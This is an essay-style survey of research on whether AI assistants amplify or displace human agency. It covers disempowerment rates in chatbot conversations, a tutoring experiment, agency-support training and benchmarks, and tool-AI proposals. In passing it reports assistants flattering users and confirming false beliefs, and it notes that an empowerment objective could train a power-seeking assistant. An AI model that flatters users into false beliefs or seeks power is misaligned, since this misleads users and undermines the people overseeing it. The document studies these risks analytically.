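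A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Reality distortion potential exists when the assistant could lead the user to false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion. Value judgement distortion potential exists when users let the assistant decide what is right or wrong, and action distortion potential exists when they hand over decisions or actions that depend on their values. Each has four levels, from none to severe. Asking "should I send this now?" shows mild action distortion potential, which becomes severe when someone outsources many decisions across different parts of life.

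Severe cases were rare. Severe reality distortion potential, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and the rates for the other two kinds were each between 0.01% and 0.1%. Sharma and colleagues point out that a low rate can still mean many cases. At 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

When moderate cases are included, the rates vary widely by subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with about 5% for healthcare and wellness and under 1% for software development. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled roughly 60% of the sample, so differences between models are unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Much the same model helps programmers fix bugs, with little risk to anyone's autonomy, and writes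 complete messages for people to send to their partners.

Many of the worrying conversations look like close collaboration. In one cluster, users asked for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and the assistant supplied the wording, the emojis and instructions on how long to wait before sending. Users mostly sought this out, asking for verdicts and scripts and seldom pushing back. The assistant contributed too, since the most common way it could distort someone's view of reality was by flattering them and agreeing with what they already believed. Because that tendency comes from the model, it would probably show up in many products built on it.

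Actual harm is harder to count. In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018% they found signs that the user had done something they regretted. In one cluster, people sent messages the AI had drafted and then said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers think these rates are probably lower bounds, because most people who regret a message don't go back and tell the chatbot.

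The exact rates warrant caution. In a validation test, over 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a classifier could do that well while often confusing moderate cases with severe ones. The definition of disempowerment also doesn't match loss of agency as used here. Sharma and colleagues don't count the loss of a skill as disempowering unless the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values, so someone who has GPS isn't disempowered by losing the ability to navigate by the stars. They also can't measure effects on people outside the conversation, such as a worker whose employer has replaced them with Claude.

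The researchers' most troubling finding for product designers is that, among conversations users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds. The people who leave ratings may be unusual, and they rate an exchange before they know how things turn out. Still, a company that adjusted its assistant to maximise approval could easily make it more disempowering without meaning to. The researchers also allow for another explanation, that people may really want to defer. If so, a product that kept returning decisions to its users would override that wish for the sake of their agency.

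### The same model as an answer machine and as a tutor

Usage data can't establish what a default does, because people choose their own products and settings. The best controlled evidence on the effect of defaults comes from a study in a school, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025).

Nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey took part in a series of mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised on set problems and then took an exam on the same material without help. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, a plain chat window connected to OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with a prompt telling it to guide students with hints and not give away the answer.

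Both versions helped during practice. Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. But on the exam, the GPT Base students did 17% worse than those who had never had AI, while the GPT Tutor students did about as well as that group. The GPT Base students had often just asked for the answer, and they didn't seem to realise that they had learned less.

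The developers removed most of the harm by changing the text that GPT-4 received before each conversation, without retraining the model. This is strong evidence that a default can matter a great deal even when the model stays the same.

But the two versions differed in more than whether they would give answers. The GPT Tutor prompt also included the correct solution to each problem and teachers' advice about common mistakes. GPT-4 without this help got many of the problems wrong, so some of GPT Tutor's large advantage during practice probably came from better information. Judging by the exam, GPT Tutor didn't make students worse at mathematics, but it didn't measurably make them better either. If amplifying agency means leaving people more capable than they would otherwise have been, the exam result doesn't show that even the better default did this.

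How much an exam without AI measures is also debatable, since an accountant who will always have a calculator loses little by forgetting long division. The objection is weaker for the students, because they were there to learn mathematics, and the plain version undermined that aim while appearing to help.

Three trials from 2026 show that much depends on things other than the default. In Sierra Leone, Google DeepMind found that eight weeks of teacher-led sessions with a Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress there, though the students who were already strongest gained the most. *One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, studied 18 Tennessee middle schools that used the learning platform Khan Academy with an AI tutor. The gains were small and similar to those from the platform alone, because students seldom used the tutor. At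 a US university, Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

We can't tell from these trials which default is best, because they differ in the students' ages, the product, the teacher's role and the measure of success. For example, a final grade includes coursework and an instructor's judgement, which a test score may not. Even so, the trials make it hard to believe that a product designed for teaching will reliably teach. The Tennessee result is perhaps the most useful for thinking about defaults, because even an excellent default can't do much for students who don't open the tutor.

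### Copilots and AI employees

Sellers also frame their products with names. "Copilot" implies that a person is in control, while "AI employee" implies that the buyer can fill a position with software. These names don't reliably correspond to two kinds of AI.

GitHub Copilot began in 2021 as a tool that suggested the next lines of code while a programmer typed. In May 2025 GitHub added an agent to it. A programmer can now assign the agent a problem, leave it to work in the background and come back to a set of proposed changes. The product is still called Copilot, but the programmer's role is quite different when using the agent.

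At the other extreme, the start-up Artisan put up billboards in San Francisco in 2024 that said "Stop Hiring Humans". It was selling a sales agent that finds potential customers and writes emails to them. Its chief executive later said the company didn't want people to stop hiring humans, and Artisan kept hiring them itself. The slogan seems to have been mostly a way to get attention. A sales team could have used the same software to write first drafts, and a vendor selling it for that use might well have called it a copilot.

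A product's label is more likely to affect its design when the pricing matches the label. In 2025 GitHub charged businesses a monthly fee for each person who used Copilot. Intercom, which sells customer service software, charged 99 cents each time its AI agent Fin resolved a customer's question. A seller paid per user loses money when a customer lays off those users, so it has some reason to make them more productive and less reason to make them unnecessary. A seller paid per completed task earns nothing when the software passes a case to a person, so its engineers have a standing reason to make that happen less often.

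The definition of a completed task also matters under the second arrangement. Intercom counted a question as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped, or if they left without asking for more help. Presumably some of those who left had solved their problem and others had given up. A designer who wanted to protect customers' agency would make it easy to reach a human, but under this pricing the seller would lose a fee for each customer who reached one.

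Neither per-seat nor per-task pricing determines who gains or loses agency. A company can pay by the seat for a tool that lets five people do the work of eight, then buy only five seats. A person running a small shop alone can pay by the task for customer service they could never have staffed, and have more time for decisions only they can make. Pricing gives the seller a reason to prefer one design, but the buyer still decides what to do with the staff.

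The label on an AI product doesn't seem to have much effect on what buyers do with their staff. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Interviews can't establish how much of the reduced hiring AI caused, but they suggest that a company can end up with fewer people without buying a product called an AI employee.

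Anthropic is a more extreme case. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees. Employees produced more code and closed more sales per person, and hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement. Over the same period, junior positions became a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. So the same tools may have amplified existing employees' agency while leaving fewer openings for people who hoped to join. Existing staff also had trouble keeping up with their agents' output. Even for employees in non-technical jobs, reading everything their agents wrote would have taken half the working week.

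A product's label might by itself affect staffing by changing which budget pays for the product. A manager who buys a "copilot" will probably charge it to the software budget, but one who buys an "AI employee" may use money set aside for a vacancy, which would then go unfilled. This seems plausible, but it would take a study of purchasing decisions to know how often it happens.

Statements by company leaders raise the same problem as labels. On 1 May 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people". There is no particular reason to doubt that he wants this, but OpenAI sells general models to customers who use them for many purposes, and a business can use one to answer calls that its employees used to answer. The statement would mean more if it led OpenAI to change what its models do by default, what it charges for or what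 it allows customers to build.

### Defaults that developers write down

Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. These documents are closer to actual design than slogans are, because the companies intend to train or test their models against them.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Human agency is an explicit aim, but OpenAI makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Its models should serve what people value, within limits the company sets, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value.

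These two values usually agree. They conflict in cases like the Turkish classroom, where a student who types "just give me the answer" has clearly stated an intention. A model could offer a hint, on the grounds that the student values passing the exam, or it could give the answer as asked. OpenAI has moved from detailed rules towards judgement in such cases, so one would have to observe the models to find out which they do.

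In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of its Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it develops itself. The draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. Under it, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training at the time, and it planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

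Human control in this sense differs from the agency of the people a model affects. A model that always stops when an authorised person tells it to could still take over every decision in a claims department if that person never told it to stop. Microsoft's rules mainly guard against a model that acts against its owners' wishes, so they would do little for a clerk whose employer wants the model to do the clerk's job.

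### Who can override a default, and what it costs

Most users can override a default with one sentence, such as a request for a finished essay, and if a product refuses, they can usually open another one. The GPT Tutor prompt worked in Bastani's experiment partly because the school decided which version each class would use. A student at home with a phone wouldn't have that restriction. A default that protects people from a choice they want to make therefore needs some institution, such as a school or an employer, to keep it in place.

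A business that builds on a general model has more control over the model's behaviour than its users do. It writes the instructions that the model receives before any conversation starts. Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec said explicitly that developers could change many default behaviours, within limits the company set. Technically, this takes only the time needed to write and test about a page of text. A business with a copy of the weights can also retrain the model.

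It may be easier to convert the tutor that protects learning into the one that harms it than the reverse. A programmer could turn GPT Tutor into something like GPT Base by deleting most of the prompt. To turn GPT Base into GPT Tutor, teachers had to supply solutions and typical mistakes for each problem, and somebody would have to do that again for every new topic. More capable models can now solve most school mathematics problems by themselves, which reduces this work, but they still lack information about what a particular class has misunderstood. By the conversion test, the two tutors are still close to being the same technology.

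The model's developer can override its own defaults for everyone at once, and has commercial reasons to do so. If the ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied are typical, an assistant that declined to write people's breakup messages, or asked them what they thought before giving a verdict, would get fewer thumbs-up in the short run. A company could accept the lower ratings, but it would have to keep accepting them each time a competitor released an assistant that simply did what people asked.

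## Can a model be trained to amplify people's agency?

Anyone who controlled GPT Tutor's prompt could remove the tutoring. Training could instead build support for people's agency into the model, but to reward that support, a developer would have to define agency as a quantity that a computer can estimate.

### Empowerment as a quantity

The best-known candidate is *empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined in 2005. It measures how much control an agent has over its surroundings, where "agent" means anything that acts, such as a robot or a person. The empowerment of an agent in state s is

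E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

A is a sequence of actions, and S′ is the state of the world afterwards. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much learning the agent's actions reduces uncertainty about the later state. The maximum is taken over every possible way of choosing the actions. Engineers call this quantity a channel capacity, because the same formula gives the most information a noisy telephone line can carry. Here the actions are the message, and the later state is what is received.

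*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that, without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes. Suppose a technician can flip one of four switches, and each lights a different lamp. The technician's empowerment is then log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If two of the switches light the same lamp, only three outcomes remain and empowerment falls to about 1.58 bits. If all four light the same lamp, empowerment is zero, which *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes as having no control over the environment. Unreliable switches would also lower empowerment.

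A technician who never touches the switches has as much empowerment as one who uses them all day. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses the maximum only to score a situation, not to predict what the person will do. Its measure also lets the person adjust their actions as they see the results, whereas Klyubin and colleagues fix the whole sequence of actions in advance.

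### From the machine's control to the person's

A robot that maximised its own empowerment would seek positions that gave it many options, which would be unlikely to amplify anyone else's agency. *AvE* (Assistance via Empowerment; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) instead rewarded the robot for the person's empowerment, adding some multiple of it to an ordinary reward, such as one for avoiding collisions.

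They contrast two ways a robot could help someone down a hallway full of heavy objects. It could carry the person to the other end, or clear a path and let them walk. Their method favours clearing the path, because that lets the person reach more places. The robot doesn't need to know where the person wants to go.

Du and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid where heavy blocks surrounded a person. They compared the empowerment method with a robot that guessed the person's goal from their movements. When the guessing robot had a list of two possible goals that included the true one, the person always reached it, in 2.6 steps on average. When the true goal was missing from the list, the person reached it only 55% of the time, partly because the robot sometimes put a block on top of it. With the empowerment method, the person always succeeded but took 4.8 steps. In a second experiment,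 real people steered a simulated lunar lander with help from software that used a rough substitute for empowerment. The software learned to steady the craft, and people landed it more often.

The grid results suggest that leaving options open is most useful when a machine can't infer what people want. As machines get better at this, the practical reason for empowering people weakens, and a developer would need to value people's agency for its own sake.

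Channel capacity can also be an odd measure of agency. An airliner's cockpit has hundreds of switches, so an untrained passenger in the pilot's seat would have very high empowerment. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that the measure has no clear link to people's ability to reach goals and ignores the limits of human reasoning. Their alternative uses a model of how people behave when they have a given goal to estimate a person's chance of reaching each possible goal, with a discount for delay. With the parameter they recommend, a person's power is the logarithm of the sum of the squares of those chances.

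Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. Someone who can bring about either of two outcomes with certainty has log₂(1 + 1), or 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, and so has a 50% chance of reaching whichever of four outcomes they aim for, has log₂(4 × 0.25), or 0 bits. This measure seems closer to what people mean by power, but it depends on a trustworthy model of human behaviour. The paper is also purely theoretical. Heitzig and Potham also had to decide how to weigh one person's power against another's, since a machine can empower its user at someone else's expense.

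### Teaching an assistant when to stop

These quantities are very hard to compute for a language model because there are so many possible texts. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) introduces a shortcut for software that suggests code while a programmer types. The method, called Empower, assumes that people exercise little control when they write predictable text. An assistant may as well write the predictable parts, but it should stop and let the programmer decide when several continuations are plausible.

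The method starts with a finished program and picks a random point in it. A language model then estimates how likely each following token (a word or part of a word) is, given the text before it. Empower selects the longest stretch whose negative log-likelihood stays under a threshold, which is the same as multiplying the probabilities and stopping before the product falls below a cut-off. The researchers fine-tune the assistant to write exactly that stretch and no more. With a cut-off of 0.5, four tokens might look like this:

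| Token | Probability | Running product | Above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.900 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.855 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.684 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.137 | No |

The assistant learns to write three tokens here and leave the fourth to the programmer. The threshold only selects training examples. After training, the tendency to stop is in the assistant's weights, with no separate rule that someone could read or edit.

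The link to empowerment is looser than one would expect from the name. Ellis and colleagues replace channel capacity with the mutual information between the programmer's next token and the rest of the program. This can't be larger than the uncertainty about the next token, which they estimate from the probability a model assigns to the text. Predictable text therefore has little empowerment in their sense, but so can unpredictable text, since a variable's name can be hard to guess and still hardly matter.

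A more serious problem is that predictable decisions can be important. Suppose a technician signs off 99% of the aircraft that pass their final tests. The signature is so predictable that it carries only about 0.08 bits of information, so a method like Empower would fill it in automatically. But airlines want the signature because of the other 1%. This may not matter much in code completion, where the programmer can delete a bad suggestion, but it would matter for an agent that acted in the world on the same principle.

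### What the trials of Empower found

In a double-blind study, 18 people each worked on a programming problem alone for 25 minutes and then with each of two assistants for 15 minutes. One assistant was trained with Empower, and the other was an untrained model whose suggestions the researchers had capped at 20 tokens. 78% of participants said they would rather use the Empower assistant. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The Empower assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333.

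These results are encouraging, but they don't establish that the programmers had more agency. By these averages, each person accepted about 17 suggestions from the Empower assistant and 21 from the other assistant, so they may have liked Empower partly because it interrupted them less. Preference is also a poor guide to agency, since Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them.

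The human study also used a much lower threshold than the simulations. The simulations used a setting that corresponds to a cut-off of about 0.8, which would end the example above after two tokens. The researchers chose a setting that corresponds to about 0.06 for the human study, because people in a pilot tended to prefer it. At that setting, the assistant would have written the fourth token too. How much an "empowering" assistant does for its user therefore depends partly on the threshold its developer chooses.

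The simulations tested the method on 554 competition problems, with a larger language model in the role of the programmer. The paper reports that the simulated programmer's success rate rose by an average of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline. In the detailed results, that figure matches only one pairing, in which Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B model helped a larger Llama model and success rose from 9.7% to 28.2%. The baseline in that pairing was a model the researchers had trained to write the next 20 tokens, whatever they were. The same model without this extra training did better, reaching 17.0%, and the gain over it is about 66%. Empower still beat every baseline in every pairing, so the method seems to work, though the gain is less than 192% in most cases.

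All the assistants were small by current standards, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The work covered only code completion on puzzles, and Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that real code often looks quite different. The programs in the training data also came from a language model, not from people.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

Empower helps without asking questions. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to find out what its user wants. They argue that ordinary training makes assistants passive because it rewards each reply separately. An answer that looks complete but relies on a wrong guess can then get a higher reward than a question that would have led to the right answer.

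The method scores each possible reply by how the conversation goes over the next few turns, with another language model playing the user. The reward combines success at the task, a penalty for making the user read and write too much, and a rating of how engaging the conversation was. In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words without being asked. The trained model asks about such choices first.

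On simulated document editing, a judge's rating of interactivity rose from 46 out of 100 for the original Llama-3.1-8B model to 92 for the best-rated trained version. Prompting the original model to ask questions raised its rating only to 62. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. People complained that the prompted version kept asking the same questions. Prompting can be very effective, as it was with GPT Tutor, but at least for this small model, training worked better for getting it to ask questions at the right time.

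The trained model still often misjudged when to ask for clarification. On a separate set of questions, it asked in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16%, but it directly answered only 72% of the clear questions, down from 90%.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) raise doubts about training with simulated users. They trained assistants that differed only in the simulated user, then asked 283 people to compare them. An assistant trained with a role-playing model won 51% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. One trained with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58%. Role-playing models tend to be more cooperative and organised than real people, who leave things out and change direction. Wu and colleagues found that training with role-played users did benefit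 real people, but they used a different model and reward, so it is hard to say how far their result would generalise.

Neither project rewarded its assistant for leaving decisions with the user. A model can ask excellent questions and then do all the work itself. *CollabBench* (2026) has a similar limitation. It trains and tests a model in cooperative games with simulated partners of varied personalities, but measures final performance by the game score or the number of steps, so a model that took over the game could do well on both.

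### Benchmarks for agency support

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) measured something closer to agency itself. They chose six assistant behaviours that they think support it, and used a language model to write 500 test messages for each. Another model scored the replies of 25 assistants, starting each reply at ten points and deducting points for each fault.

| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
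|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asking for crucial information that the request leaves out | 24.2% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Respecting a user's unusual values instead of steering them towards conventional ones | 42.1% |
| Correct Misinformation | Pointing out a false claim without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user, even if they ask the assistant to make it | 39.2% |
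| Encourage Learning | Guiding a student without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or professional adviser | 33.0% |

Newer models asked far more clarifying questions, but Anthropic's scores on social boundaries fell from around 90% in the Claude 3.5 generation to between 12% and 24% in the Claude 4 generation. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst at respecting unusual values. xAI's models were among the best at correcting misinformation and the worst at leaving important decisions to the user.

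Some of these criteria are debatable. An adult may reasonably ask for a firm recommendation about a job offer, and withholding it could seem condescending. When 468 people marked a sample of the replies, they often disagreed. Sturgeon and colleagues recommend using the benchmark for diagnosis, not as a training target.

More recent models still have trouble with agency. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, in simulated six-turn conversations. On measures of agency and purpose, the models showed the desired behaviour 56.0% of the time and avoided the harmful behaviour 43.9% of the time. For learning and skills, the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. In one case, a user was weighing two jobs, and the assistant began with a recommendation. With simulated teenagers, the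 models were less likely to suggest small steps that the user could try alone.

ImpactBench also adapted the criteria from HumanAgencyBench. The models showed the supportive behaviours in 72.7% of tests but avoided the harmful ones in only 45.8%. The tests used longer conversations and a different way of marking than the 2025 tests, so the better scores aren't evidence of progress.

Both benchmarks judge the assistant's behavior without measuring its effect on the user. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes to measure whether repeated help leaves users more, equally or less capable of acting on their own. The exam in the Turkish school did this for a few mathematics lessons. Measuring the effect on users is slower and more expensive than having one model mark another, which is probably why it is rare, but it comes much closer to testing whether an assistant amplifies agency.

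### Agents built for joint work

Training a model to ask or stop at the right moment doesn't make the rest of its work more transparent. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) think that real collaboration requires research on problems that the pursuit of automation tends to neglect. Two of their proposals concern what people can see of an agent's work and how quickly the agent responds.

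They call for "white-box agents" that reveal their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as they work, so that a person can step in partway. Most current agents are black boxes in that developers judge them by the final result. To build white-box agents, developers would need process traces, which are records of the steps experts take to reach a result. A model trained on a thousand finished Renaissance paintings, but no sketches or revisions, might produce another painting but couldn't talk anyone through making one.

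To illustrate the difference, Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without open-source software, where AI learns to write programs directly as machine code, which people can't read. Unger and Narayanan expect that engineers would find such a tool dystopian and that it would replace them rather than amplify their abilities. In reality, coding agents write source code, which engineers can check, correct and build on.

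Speed matters for a similar reason. If a colleague left the room for 20 minutes after every question, you could at best delegate work to them, but you couldn't have a conversation. An agent that answered within seconds would let a person keep the problem in mind and redirect the work early.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reaches a related conclusion, starting from concerns about safety. Companies tell users to review what agents do but seldom give them the means to do it well, and long use of automation can erode the skills that reviewing requires. The paper argues that developers should give the needs of human overseers as much weight as the agent's capabilities.

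These proposals would probably help, but they don't clearly favour amplifying AI over displacing AI. Unger and Narayanan note that companies already collect process traces, some from their own employees, and often to automate the work. A record of how an expert diagnoses a fault can teach a model to explain its diagnosis to a technician, or to make the diagnosis without a technician. Speed likewise makes an agent better at both helping and replacing someone who answers the telephone.

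Software is the closest thing to a test of the agenda, because its output is already readable and there are public records of how people produced it. Unger and Narayanan count those records among the reasons that AI development has focused so heavily on coding. People now use the resulting tools in ways that both amplify and displace their agency, since they direct most Claude Code sessions but leave the methods largely to the agent. Readable output also helps only people who have time to read it, and even Anthropic's staff often lack that time.

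### Would the trained model be a distinct artifact?

An inspector could probably recognise some of these models by their behaviour. The Empower assistant's suggestions were about half as long as its rival's, and CollabLLM asked about ambiguous questions three times as often as the model it came from. In ImpactBench, models' rates of avoiding harmful behaviour ranged from 30% to 68%. An inspector could use these scores to say that one model supports people better than another, but the scores fall along a range rather than into two separate kinds. The mixed results for Anthropic and xAI also mean that a model's place in the range depends on which behaviours the inspector cares about.

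A score can also depend on details of the test. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked clarifying questions far more often than other models of its time, but its score dropped with almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit. Sturgeon and colleagues didn't find this sensitivity in other models. Still, an inspector who tested a model without the instructions a business adds could misjudge the product.

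### How easily could someone undo it?

The methods in these studies suggest that the training would be easy to reverse, though nobody in them tried. Wu and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Anyone who has the files can recover the original model by leaving out the extra weights. Ellis and colleagues trained their assistants with a single pass through 4,138 examples on one machine with eight processors. Retraining an assistant to write longer suggestions would presumably take about as much computing.

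Ellis and colleagues also mention that someone could train an assistant to maximise its own empowerment, which would make it seek power. They think their method avoids this risk because it focuses on collaboration with people. But that focus comes from how they use the method, and the same formula could train a power-seeking assistant if it counted the assistant's actions instead of the person's.

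A company that can't retrain a model could work around the training with a scaffold. If the assistant stops after each predictable stretch, a short program could accept every suggestion and ask for the next one. If the assistant asks questions, another model could answer them. Both research projects built something like this to run their experiments. In the simulations by Ellis and colleagues, a language model decided whether to accept the suggestions, and in those by Wu and colleagues, a language model answered the assistant's questions. These systems ran without a person. Such a system might do worse than an agent designed to work alone, but it would take very little effort to build.

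Claude's scores on social boundaries fell, which suggests that a developer's own later training can also remove a supportive behaviour, perhaps unintentionally. Under the conversion test, an amplifying model would therefore be separate from a displacing one only as long as its developer and anyone building on it wanted to keep it that way.

### Does the training also improve autonomous AI?

The direct spillover may be fairly small. Suh and colleagues found that their best assistant improved most in clarity, detail and cultural sensitivity, while its numerical accuracy and code correctness did not change significantly. They conclude that the training mostly changed how the assistant engaged with users and had little effect on its ability to solve problems. This is probably the best evidence that developers can advance one kind of AI without advancing the other, though it comes from a model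 with only 3 billion parameters.

The other experiments are harder to interpret. CollabLLM's accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 11.0% to 16.5%, and its success rate on coding problems rose from 9.3% to 13.0%. But these scores came from conversations with a simulated user, so the model may have obtained better information without becoming better at mathematics. Empower raised the success rate of two models working together, but a company could use such a pair to write software without a programmer.

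Some skills that make a model a good collaborator would also make it easier to leave unattended. For example, an agent that asks the right question at the start is less likely to need correction later. Ellis and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to agents that take an action for a person when they predict the person would take it. Better models can predict more of what people do, so an agent that kept the same threshold for acting would leave people less and less to decide. Researchers could directly measure how much training a model to amplify agency also improves its ability to work alone. They would have each assistant attempt whole tasks alone before and after the training, and compare the results with how much control its users gained.

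## Would narrow or less autonomous AI be a separate technology?

Training can make a general model better at supporting people, but whoever controls the model can probably undo the training or work around it. Limits on what a system can do might create a more durable difference. A system that covers only storms, or can only answer questions, might need much more than a new prompt before anyone could use it to replace people. AI safety researchers have developed versions of this idea for more than a decade.

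### What each proposal would remove

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case for "tool AI". Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticised a research group for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent with goals. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to use or ignore. In his account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, but a tool then displays the answer, while an agent carries it out. He thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all software, so advanced AI could run in "tool mode" too.

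This is a good argument that nobody has to build agents. But a programmer who can replace "execute" with "display" can usually reverse the change, so tool mode offers little protection against someone who wants an agent. Karnofsky accepted that some people might build agents to gain power, and thought the right response was to stop them with security measures.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether highly capable AI would be a single mind-like agent. Drexler describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that perform particular tasks and can also develop new services. Agents would be one kind of product among many. Drexler's example of a safe service is language translation, which could become superhuman without the system pursuing any wider goal. Drexler still expects AI to enable "incremental yet potentially thorough automation of human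 tasks", so the proposal is not a way to keep people in their jobs.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide an AI system's agency into three parts: affordances (the actions open to it), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence (knowledge and reasoning). They think a system needs all three to pose the dangers that worry them, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have no goals and could only answer questions with probabilities. They also discuss narrow agents, such as self-driving cars, whose intelligence covers only one domain.

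The Scientist AI would have two components. A world model would propose theories to explain the data, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit well. An inference machine would then answer questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose two theories could explain an engine's vibration. One has a weight of 0.7 and implies a 1% chance of failure on the next flight, while the other has a weight of 0.3 and implies a 40% chance. The system would report 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.40, or 12.7%. A system that picked the more likely theory would report 1%. Either way, someone else would have to decide whether the aircraft should fly. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, researchers had tried these inference methods only on small, specialised problems, so it was unclear whether they would work at the scale of a leading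 model.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023; last revised March 2025) is more directly concerned with AI replacing people. The essay's website locates the danger in systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and recommends "Tool AI" instead. In the essay, Aguirre also calls for hard global limits that would hold AI's general capability to about human level. Those limits might prevent AI from overpowering people, but they wouldn't necessarily protect people's roles, because AI only about as capable as a person could still replace many people if it cost less than their salaries.

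| Proposal | What it would remove | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tool AI | The step that carries out the chosen action | General intelligence, used for advice |
| Drexler's AI services | The single agent with open-ended goals | General ability, spread across many services |
| Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI | Goals, and every action except answering | Broad knowledge and reasoning |
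| Aguirre's Tool AI | The combination of high intelligence, generality and autonomy | Systems without that full combination |

These proposals separate AI that acts from AI that advises, or general AI from narrow AI. Neither division matches the one between displacing and amplifying human agency. If the Automator's software only displays instructions, it executes nothing, like Google Maps, but it still leaves its wearer almost nothing to decide. A Scientist AI that reliably predicted the results of experiments could reduce a laboratory's need for scientists without ever acting on its own.

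### Gwern's objection

The best-known objection to tool AI is that agents will outcompete tools economically and also be more intelligent. The pseudonymous writer Gwern makes this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016 and revised since.

The economic argument is that people want results rather than advice, and that they slow down the systems they supervise. A driver wants to arrive, and an investor wants profits. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a process takes, better software can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading algorithm's decisions, so better software can at most double the algorithm's speed.

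Human involvement therefore takes up a larger share of a job's total time as the software gets faster. Suppose an agent drafts an inspection report in 50 minutes and a technician checks it in 10. If the agent were ten times as fast, the job would take 15 minutes instead of 60, but the technician's check would account for two-thirds of that time, up from one-sixth.

People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", players compete with the help of chess programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players won by choosing well among the moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, Gwern says, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

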